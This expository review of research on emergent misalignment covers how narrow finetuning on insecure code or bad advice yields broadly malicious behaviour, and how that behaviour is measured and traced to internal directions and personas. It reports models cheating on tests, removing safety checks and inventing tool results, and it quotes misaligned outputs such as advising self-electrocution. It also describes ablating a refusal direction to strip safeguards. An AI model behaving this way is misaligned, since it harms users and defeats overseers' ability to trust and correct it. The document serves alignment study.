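# Shared representations in finetuned language models and why narrow training can produce a broadly misaligned persona

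## Narrow training, broad misbehaviour and the shared-feature hypothesis

Emergent misalignment is harmful or malicious behaviour that a language model shows on unrelated prompts after further training on one narrow kind of bad example. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a chat model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier that year by training models on insecure code, and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Other groups have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and other kinds of data.

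Researchers still do not know why training a model on one topic changes its behaviour on so many others. One explanation, the shared-feature hypothesis, is that the model already has an internal feature for a bad character, that different kinds of narrow training strengthen this same feature, and that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

### The insecure-code experiment

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights to make the answers in those examples more probable. Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant supplies code with a security vulnerability. The user has not asked for the vulnerability, and the assistant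 does not mention it.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get quick cash or called for the eradication of humanity. The training examples contain no such content.

Most answers were still normal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives Betley and colleagues' misalignment rates as 20% of sampled answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained,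 Not Misaligned* that the original team chose the eight questions afterwards for the interesting behaviour they produced. The 6% rate is therefore the better guide to how often the finetuned model misbehaves on varied questions. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points overall and by 23.1 on questions about deception. They found the effect much less reliably in open models.

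Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same user requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed well behaved, so training on code alone does not cause broad misalignment. The second, more informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, which Betley and colleagues interpreted to mean that a malicious author was no longer needed to explain the flawed code.

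That control does not fully hold for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment under the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, averaged over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the note after educational training, so the original result still holds for that model. In GPT-4.1, the educational framing seems to have made some of the misalignment depend on context instead of preventing it.

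The loss (the quantity that training lowers) depends only on the probability of the code in the examples, not on the model's advice about money or views about humanity. At least two learned changes therefore fit the examples. The model could learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour (a narrow solution), or learn to behave badly in general, which includes writing insecure code (a broad solution). Betley and colleagues' model ended up partway towards the broad solution.

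### Directions, steering and the example of refusal

Many of the experiments on open models finetune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it. The model then computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, which has about 26 million entries, a rank-32 adapter trains roughly 330,000 numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after finetuning.

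The models are transformers, which carry a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer first adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then adds the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on that position alone. The numbers in the vector at any given point are the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that Nadaf studied, the vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers.

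Many researchers suspect that such a network represents a concept as a direction in this space, with activations lying further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find a candidate direction is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Doing this with misaligned and aligned answers gives a misalignment direction. Researchers compare two directions u and v using cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would explain. Random vectors are a weak baseline, however, for models that have so much else in common.

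A direction may correlate with a behaviour without helping to cause it. Steering and ablation test whether it plays a causal role. Steering adds a multiple of the direction r to the activations x while the model runs, x′ = x + αr. Ablation removes the component of the activations along r, x′ = x − (x·r)r, with r scaled to length one. If steering produces the behaviour and ablation stops it, there is good evidence that the direction helps cause it.

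The standard example is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference, repeating this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then kept the single direction that worked best on separate validation prompts. Ablating that direction throughout the network largely removed the models' ability to refuse harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. In each model, one direction controlled refusal across many topics, including weapons, fraud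 and slander. Emergent misalignment also spreads across topics, so a single direction was an obvious thing to look for.

Later work on refusal gives reason to interpret such a result cautiously. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In the model where they compared the directions, cosines were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Steering along any of them still raised refusal in much the same way, with differences mostly in the style of the refusals. Ablating the safety direction left many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests in place. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, reviews further complications,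 including experiments that separate a model's representation of harmfulness from its refusal. Two directions can therefore have the same effect under steering and still be different representations, so similar steering effects alone do not show that two misaligned models share a representation.

Mean differences also require the researcher to choose the contrast beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this choice. This second, smaller network learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a very large dictionary. Each feature, or SAE latent, has its own direction, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and ranked the latents by how much their activity increased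 after narrow finetuning. One latent whose activity increased, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, is the best-known candidate for the shared feature. A persona here is a simulated character whose traits hold across topics.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The shared-feature hypothesis bundles together claims that come from different papers and need different evidence.

The shared-feature hypothesis is that different narrow finetunes change the same representation. Soligo and colleagues proposed this for misalignment directions in 2025. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo and colleagues found cosines mostly above 0.8 between directions from models trained on different datasets. The hypothesis could be false even if all those models misbehave broadly. Training on bad medical advice might strengthen a feature for a careless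 adviser, while training on insecure code might strengthen one for a saboteur, and a judge that returns a single score would not distinguish the two. Domingues and colleagues found models that misbehaved at similar overall rates but in quite different patterns.

The pre-existence claim is that the representation was there before the narrow finetuning began. Wang and colleagues found that training with a bare reward signal, which contains far less information than written examples, also produced broad misalignment, and they suggested that the training was "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model". Finding the same representation in several finetuned models does not establish this, because finetunes that begin from the same weights and use data in the same question-and-answer format might each build the same new structure. The better test is to extract the representation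 from the untouched model and then see whether finetuning uses it. Even a positive result would not show where the representation came from, because a released chat model has already been through pretraining and later training as an assistant, and either stage could have produced it.

The preference claim is that training favours the broad solution over the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues argued for it in a second paper (2026), which Li and colleagues summarise as the view that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task. The starting model could have a feature for bad character that every narrow finetune strengthens, even if the broad solution is not the easier one. For example, training might reach the broad solution only if it runs too long. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear late, after their models had learned most of the coding task,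 which one would not expect if the broad solution were simply quicker to learn. "Easier" can also mean that a smaller change to the weights fits the examples equally well, which is compatible with a late onset. Testing the claim therefore requires first specifying how to measure which solution is easier.

All of this assumes that the representation helps cause the misbehaviour. A feature could become more active in every misaligned model without contributing to the bad answers, and only interventions such as steering and ablation can rule that out.

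### Sharing within one checkpoint and universality across models

Similar representations in two models mean different things depending on the models' origins. If the models started from different random weights and were trained separately, the similarity is a case of universality. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2015 on "convergent learning", in which networks with different starting weights often developed features with similar functions. The most ambitious version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that representations grow more alike as networks get larger, even between images and text, which suggests they converge on a common statistical model of reality.

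The evidence for that convergence has weakened. Gröger and colleagues (2026) compared the usual similarity scores with those that arise by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend with model size then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, but remained for a more limited kind of agreement, about which items are near neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for chance can itself erase a trend when the score is a maximum taken over layers, so they regard global convergence as undecided.

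The shared-feature hypothesis does not require separately trained models to share representations. Its main evidence comes from several finetunes of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights). These models start with the same features and coordinate axes, so a researcher can directly compute the cosine between their directions. The axes of separately trained models have no common meaning. In the refusal work, for example, one recipe found a controlling direction in each of 13 models. This is evidence that the models share a kind of mechanism, but each direction is a vector in its own model's space.

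Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give a clear example of sharing among finetunes of the same checkpoint. They finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. For each finetune, they ranked 368 attention heads, which are the parallel components of an attention block, by how far transplanting each head into the original model moved that model's activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three finetunes. Replacing the contributions of each finetune's own top five heads with those of the original model cut the misalignment rate from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers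 instead left rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively. The medical effect is modest compared with its control, and the test used only nine prompts. The response pairs that defined the misalignment directions also came from the medical model in all three cases, which may have made the rankings more similar.

Models finetuned from the same base model are likely to resemble each other somewhat, whatever their training data. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral models, trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks, lie close to one low-dimensional subspace of the weights. Similarity among misaligned finetunes is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds the similarity among harmless ones.

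A common origin can also matter in subliminal learning, where a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, generates unrelated data such as number sequences, and a "student" model finetuned on that data acquires the trait. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer even between different architectures and without shared starting weights, which researchers had suspected were necessary. A finding about finetunes of one checkpoint may therefore extend to other models, though that has to be shown case by case.

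### Two accounts of breadth

Even if a feature passed all these tests, we still wouldn't know why training on insecure code should strengthen it. Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of answer.

On the inference account, narrow training data act as evidence about who is writing. Authors have traits that carry over from one subject to another, so a model predicts pretraining text better if it represents what kind of author wrote it. A malicious author is more likely than a helpful one to write code with a concealed security hole. Finetuning on thousands of such examples therefore shifts the model's representation of the author, and the shift shows up on every topic because the model uses this representation on every topic. The weight updates can produce this shift without any deliberate reasoning by the model. OpenAI puts the question informally: "What sort of person would excel at the task we're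 training on", and how would that person behave elsewhere?

The accumulation account explains broad misbehaviour as a by-product of optimisation, without assuming that the model infers an author behind the training text. Training changes whichever weights lower the loss on the narrow task. Some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so that behaviour changes too.

Betley and colleagues' educational control fits the inference account well, since a teacher's request explains the security flaws without malice. It does not refute the accumulation account, because the user's messages differ between the two datasets, so the weight updates differ too, even where the code is identical. But the accumulation account does not explain why the educational version has the milder effect. Dubiński and colleagues' result with GPT-4.1 is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the inference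 account, because if the request fully explained the flawed code, the model should have learned no malice for a similar request to bring out. A defender can answer that the model has learned a bad character tied to that setting, but this makes the theory less precise.

Nadaf names three points on which the inference and accumulation accounts disagree. First, if inference is right, the link between bad code and bad character exists before finetuning starts, so the first weight update should already worsen behaviour on unrelated questions. Second, if inference is right, blocking the representation of the author throughout training should prevent broad misalignment. If broad misalignment is instead a by-product of accumulation, scattered over many weights, it should mostly survive the loss of a few dimensions. Third, the accounts differ on what happens when the same amount of bad data is spread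 over more topics. Bad advice on medicine alone might come from someone ignorant of medicine, but bad advice on medicine, money and code together points to a bad adviser. Inference therefore implies more misalignment from the mixture, while accumulation gives no reason to expect an increase.

These two accounts are not the only possible explanations. Li and colleagues question how broad the effect is. In their experiments, misalignment was weaker the further a prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activation space, which they regard as ordinary generalisation that does not require a persona. Domingues and colleagues sort the explanations into latent personas, implied intent and properties of the training process. They note that the evidence for each comes from different models, datasets and training setups, so the published results do not yet allow a direct test of one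 against another.

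## Building misaligned test models and measuring them

To study emergent misalignment, researchers have to produce it on purpose. Most papers call a model finetuned to show it a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments; this report calls it a test model. A useful test model misbehaves often enough to measure but still writes sensible answers, because researchers can learn little from a broken model about how bad behaviour spreads between topics. Finetuning on insecure code rarely achieves this in open models, which are the ones whose activations outside researchers can inspect.

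### Bad advice as training data

Edward Turner and colleagues avoided the problem in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on advice instead of code. They used other language models to write the answers for three datasets, which covered bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. The share of misaligned answers reached 40% in models with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

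Turner's team also reduced the trained part of the model to a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, a and b, and adds s(a·x)b to the matrix's output for an input x, where s is a fixed scaling factor. The added term is always a multiple of b. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the adapter has only 10,240 trainable numbers. Later layers can turn this addition into many different effects, but the adapter has little room to store separate lessons about medicine, politics and crime. Most of the broad behaviour was therefore plausibly already available in the model, although the adapter's small size alone does not prove this.

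Haseeb and Tahir trained their medical test model for just 397 weight updates, making a single pass through the data in batches of 16 examples. They computed the loss only on the assistant's words. They also trained a control model on good medical advice, and the judge found none of its 112 pilot answers misaligned.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors are often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones include more technical detail. Finetuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while finetuning it on correct answers did not. Subtle errors produced slightly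 more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which OpenAI's grader classed as incoherent.

Finetuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the data is bad. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000 examples each. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers in the health data were incorrect, compared with 75% of the examples in the code data.

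Emergent misalignment does not require bad data to undo a model's safety training, at least when the model learns from written examples. Wang and colleagues trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, on wrong advice. It became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the safety-trained GPT-4o. Before this training, the helpful-only model already scored 7% on their misalignment test, but its failures came from a few narrow areas, and about half of them were recommendations of suicide to users who had asked about an ordinary problem in their lives. Under reinforcement learning, the helpful-only models ended up more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. The helpful-only model had still been trained as an assistant, so the experiment leaves open whether finetuning damages something learned in that training.

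### From answers to a misalignment rate

The usual measurement starts with a list of questions and samples many answers to each. The judge model then scores every answer twice. The alignment prompt has separate codes for a refusal and for irrelevant Python code. The coherence prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct, so a clear but completely false answer can still score 100. With Betley and colleagues' thresholds, the result is

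misalignment rate = (answers with alignment below 30 and coherence of at least 50) / (all sampled answers).

The coherence condition matters because damaged models can look malicious. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became both incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones. When they excluded checkpoints that exceeded fixed limits on incoherence, misalignment fell below 1% for all of these datasets.

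Every part of the formula varies between papers. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of at least 70. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition of misalignment, which covers malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but not statements such as a wish for more power. They also replace incoherent answers with fresh samples, while some other groups drop them from the denominator. Dropping them can raise the rate substantially. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model gave 144 answers to nine questions, of which 109 were coherent and 56 misaligned. Its misalignment rate is 38.9% of all answers but 51.4% of the coherent ones.

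The judge is another source of variation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical answers under different judges and threshold rules and obtained rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Among other things, they varied whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. This can matter because judges may use few distinct scores; Nadaf found that his used only about ten different values on the 100-point scale. When scores cluster like this, a cut-off at 30 largely counts how often the judge gave one particular number. Gupta and colleagues also object to the standard prompt because the person asking says they are worried that the model "might be harmful", which could lead the judge to score more harshly.

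Judge models tend to agree with one another. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared three recent models as judges of the same answers. The other two models' alignment scores each correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.95. For yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was misaligned, Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance) was 0.90 for one judge and 0.76 for the other, which flagged fewer answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found a lower kappa of 0.65 between two smaller judges on their own benchmark.

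Agreement among models could still reflect a shared mistake, so comparison with people is better evidence. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied misalignment caused by examples in the prompt instead of by finetuning, had annotators label 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and 1% of the rest. If the same holds for finetuned models, the judge is more likely to miss a misaligned answer than to flag an aligned one.

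Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than absolute rates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the alignment threshold in steps from 20 to 40 on about 509,000 scored answers. It compared misalignment before and after a further round of training in 75 runs, and at every threshold more than 96% of the comparisons pointed in the same direction. A difference between a test model and its control is therefore fairly safe evidence if the same judge scored both under the same rules, but a figure such as "40% misaligned" means little unless the reader knows how the researchers scored the model.

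### The same model on different questions

Even with the judge and thresholds fixed, the choice of questions changes the rate. Haseeb and Tahir scored their three test models on two sets:

| Training data | 168 questions | Nine questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | 41.7% |

The financial model is worse than the medical model on both sets of questions. But if one paper had reported only the medical model's result on the nine questions (38.9%) and another only the financial model's result on the 168 (34.5%), a reader comparing them would conclude that medical data do more damage.

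A misaligned model has more opportunity to give a criminal answer when asked for quick ways to make money than when asked for a synonym. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) sorted questions by how susceptible a language model judged them to be to misaligned answers, and found that the more susceptible ones generally drew higher misalignment rates after finetuning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that their test models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but did not become much more willing to help with the harmful requests in StrongReject, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse.

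Nadaf's rule is to compare the rate from each question set only with its own control, never with rates from other question sets. He also treats each question, rather than each answer, as the unit of statistical evidence, because fifty answers to one question tend to resemble each other. Small question sets are therefore less informative than their answer counts imply. Haseeb and Tahir had 144 answers per model, but from only nine questions. When they resampled by question, the 95% interval for the 16-point drop in the medical model's rate ran from 5.6 to 27.1 points.

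### The log-probability margin

A second measure avoids sampling and judging altogether. The researcher fixes two answers to each question in advance, one misaligned and one aligned, and computes how probable the model finds each. Nadaf defines the log-probability margin over n questions as

M = (1/n) Σᵢ [log p(aᵢ⁺ | qᵢ) − log p(aᵢ⁻ | qᵢ)],

where qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ its misaligned answer and aᵢ⁻ an aligned answer of matched length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens, which is why the lengths must match. Haseeb and Tahir instead divide each logarithm by the number of tokens, so their margins are on a different scale from Nadaf's.

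Suppose finetuning raises the log-probability of a misaligned answer from −62 to −58 while the aligned answer stays at −50. The margin, which is the misaligned log-probability minus the aligned one, rises from −12 to −8. The misaligned answer is now about 55 times more probable, but the model would still almost never produce either answer word for word, and a judge reading a few dozen samples might see no change. Unlike a count of judged answers, the margin is also differentiable, so a researcher can compute which change in the weights would raise it fastest.

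Nadaf finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and on the educational version of the same code, then sampled 400 answers from each model. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. If anything, this reverses the order that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The judged rates were too low and noisy to study the effect of intent in a model of this size, so Nadaf relies on the more sensitive margin for that.

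However, the margin compares the probabilities a model gives to texts someone else chose, which is not the same as measuring its behaviour. It can rise because the misaligned answers gain probability or because the aligned ones lose it, and Nadaf found that it rose on average even after the educational training. It also does not rank test models well. On ten of Haseeb and Tahir's question pairs, finetuning shifted the margin by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 for the medical, financial and sports models, although the financial model gave misaligned answers clearly more often when it wrote its own. The medical model had also written both answers in every pair, which may have favoured it. A result that appears only in the margin is therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than one that also appears in what the model writes.

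### How widely the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein carried out one of the largest replications, with 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted emergent misalignment only if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse than the secure-code version. Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs. Three more met it in one run.

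Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models significantly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data. The weak replication therefore mainly concerns insecure code and is compatible with Turner's success in small models. However, the medical result may partly reflect Schreiber and Goldstein's benchmark, which includes many items about harm and human safety. These items are close to reckless medical advice, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to unrelated topics.

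There is conflicting evidence on how model size relates to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice, but the trend for code comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. They report that Dickson (2025) found uniformly low rates in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones tended to be less misaligned, but this trend was statistically uncertain. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation with size in eight open models, and they report that Dickson found misalignment rates to be highly sensitive to the format of the response. If so, two groups that train the same model on the same data could report different rates because they asked for differently formatted answers.

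A test model's misalignment rate depends on its training schedule as well as its data. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their code-trained models every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They could not stop GPT-4o partway through OpenAI's finetuning service, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. Early stopping did not work for models trained on medical advice, because those models had learned less than 40% of the task, on average, when misalignment appeared.

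Finetuning on harmless data can also produce a low rate of misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological but harmless answers. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned. If a small model trained on bad advice shows a rate of a few per cent, the cause may be that the data were unusual rather than that they were bad. A control model trained on good advice can't separate these causes, because good advice is not unusual. A stronger control is a model trained on odd but harmless data and scored on the same questions.

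The newest models in these comparisons are open models from 2026. Domingues and colleagues found only a slight overall increase in misalignment in Gemma 4 31B and almost none in Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's architecture may explain its result. A different mechanism replaces attention in 48 of the model's 64 layers, and their LoRA adapters did not modify that mechanism, although they did change the feed-forward networks in every layer. The Qwen3.8-27B result is therefore not yet clear evidence that newer models resist the effect.

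### Realignment and the length of answers

A little training on good data might undo the misaligned persona that narrow training produces. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, which they count as 120 samples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original coding data, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The repair was incomplete, however, as some kinds of misbehaviour on a broader set of tests had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

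Rao and colleagues initially saw a more dramatic effect when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice. They used Turner's risky answers and generated the safe ones with GPT-4o. The misaligned model was behaving well again within 40 safe examples, and it then appeared immune to the risky data, staying aligned even when they trained on it again.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, renewed training on risky advice made the realigned model misaligned again, so its immunity had been an artefact of the data. Rao and colleagues conclude more broadly that rapid realignment itself largely disappears and that emergent misalignment is a brittle, superficial effect.

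Nadaf replies that this goes too far. The mismatch was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues had made for their own realignment phases, not in the datasets of the work they criticise. Correcting it removed the immunity but not the misalignment. His reading fits the experiment better, since a model that becomes misaligned again on length-matched data has reproduced the effect. The artefact also does not necessarily affect OpenAI's realignment result, which came from different data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* provides further evidence that realignment is easy. It trained three open models on 12 kinds of misaligned data and then on 12 kinds of aligned data, in every combination. Misalignment was low after most of the second trainings, whichever data had caused it. Rao and colleagues are still right to warn that a superficial difference such as length can produce a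 striking result, so the good and bad answers in an experiment should match in everything except quality.

Turner's team had reported that the adapter's vectors abruptly turned in a new direction during training. Rao and colleagues looked for a similar turn by comparing the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. They saw one spike near step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and they saw repeated oscillations in later phases whether the model was getting better or worse. Nadaf objects that this is only a correlation, with no baseline for how much adapters turn in ordinary training. Still, the failure to find a matching transition weakens the case for using such a turn as a warning sign.

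### Reward hacking and a score of zero

Deliberately bad advice is artificial training data. Reward hacking is a more realistic route to misalignment. It occurs when a model earns reward during reinforcement learning by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass. Domingues and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training developers use for models they intend to release.

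OpenAI's experiments gave less clear results. Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests. They also examined a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they were more likely than non-cheating controls to claim results from tools they could not use, and to remove safety checks when this served their assigned goal. The GPT-4o version also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

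The standard questions had missed all of this because they mostly test whether a model expresses malice or recommends a crime. A model with a misalignment rate of zero on these questions may still have changed in ways that only other tests, or its activations, would reveal.

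## Finding the features that finetuning changes

Researchers compare a model's activations to see how finetuning changed it internally. They can compare its average activations over misaligned and aligned answers, compare its activations under opposing instructions, or split the activations into many small features and look for those that finetuning strengthened. These methods require the researcher to know different things beforehand, which affects what each can find.

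### The mean-difference direction

To compute a misalignment direction, Haseeb and Tahir used 50 questions, each paired with one misaligned and one aligned answer. They ran each finetuned model over these texts, recorded the residual stream after every layer, and averaged it over the tokens of each answer. The misalignment direction at layer l is the average difference between the paired vectors:

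vₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ (h̄ᵢ,ₗ⁺ − h̄ᵢ,ₗ⁻), with N = 50.

Here h̄ᵢ,ₗ⁺ is the average activation over the misaligned answer to question i, and h̄ᵢ,ₗ⁻ is the average over the aligned one. Averaging within each answer first prevents long answers from counting more than short ones. Because each question contributes one answer of each kind, the effect of the question's topic largely cancels out.

The method assumes that the two sets of answers differ mainly in alignment, and that this difference points roughly the same way for every question. If the misaligned answers are also blunter or mention crime more often, those differences do not cancel out, and the direction will partly represent bluntness or crime. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may encode content or style, so they use it to trace which parts of the model matter and not as a direct measure of misalignment.

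The researcher also has to choose a layer. Haseeb and Tahir chose layer 23 of 36, where finetuning had caused a large and consistent shift in the activations towards the misalignment direction. The cosine similarity with the direction rose by 0.07 to 0.09 in the three test models. They measured this at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, so the wording of a bad answer cannot explain the shift. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) instead chose the layer that best separated misaligned from aligned answers. It then checked that steering along the direction produced more coherent misaligned answers than steering along a random vector.

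A direction extracted this way comes from a model that is already misaligned. Nadaf raises this point about the direction that Soligo and colleagues found, which he describes as a contrast between a finetuned model and the original model. Such a direction can show what finetuning changed, but further tests are needed to establish whether the original model already had it.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is also a difference between two averages, but the researcher gets the contrasting answers without finetuning, by instructing one model to behave in two ways.

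*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure for two traits, sycophancy and hallucination. The researcher writes two kinds of system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation): a positive prompt that encourages the trait and a negative prompt that simply asks the model to be helpful. The model answers the same questions under both, and the researcher filters the answers. For each kind of prompt, the researcher averages the activations at each layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, then subtracts one average from the other to get one vector per layer.

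Most of this can run automatically. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied Chen and colleagues' pipeline to 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". A language model wrote five pairs of system prompts for each trait, and a judge scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The study kept a trait only if enough prompt pairs produced scores at least 50 points apart. This filter matters because a model may ignore an instruction to behave badly, and then the two averages would differ very little in the intended trait. *PERSONA* (2026) varied which language model wrote the prompts and found that vectors from larger models' prompts scored slightly better on a personality benchmark.

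Other choices affect what the vector means. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses negative prompts that ask for the opposite of the trait rather than for ordinary helpfulness. A malice vector built that way would run from kindness to malice, whereas one built with a neutral prompt would run from the model's normal behaviour to malice. The paper also computed versions from the average over the prompt's tokens and from the prompt's last token, but its experiments used the average over the answer.

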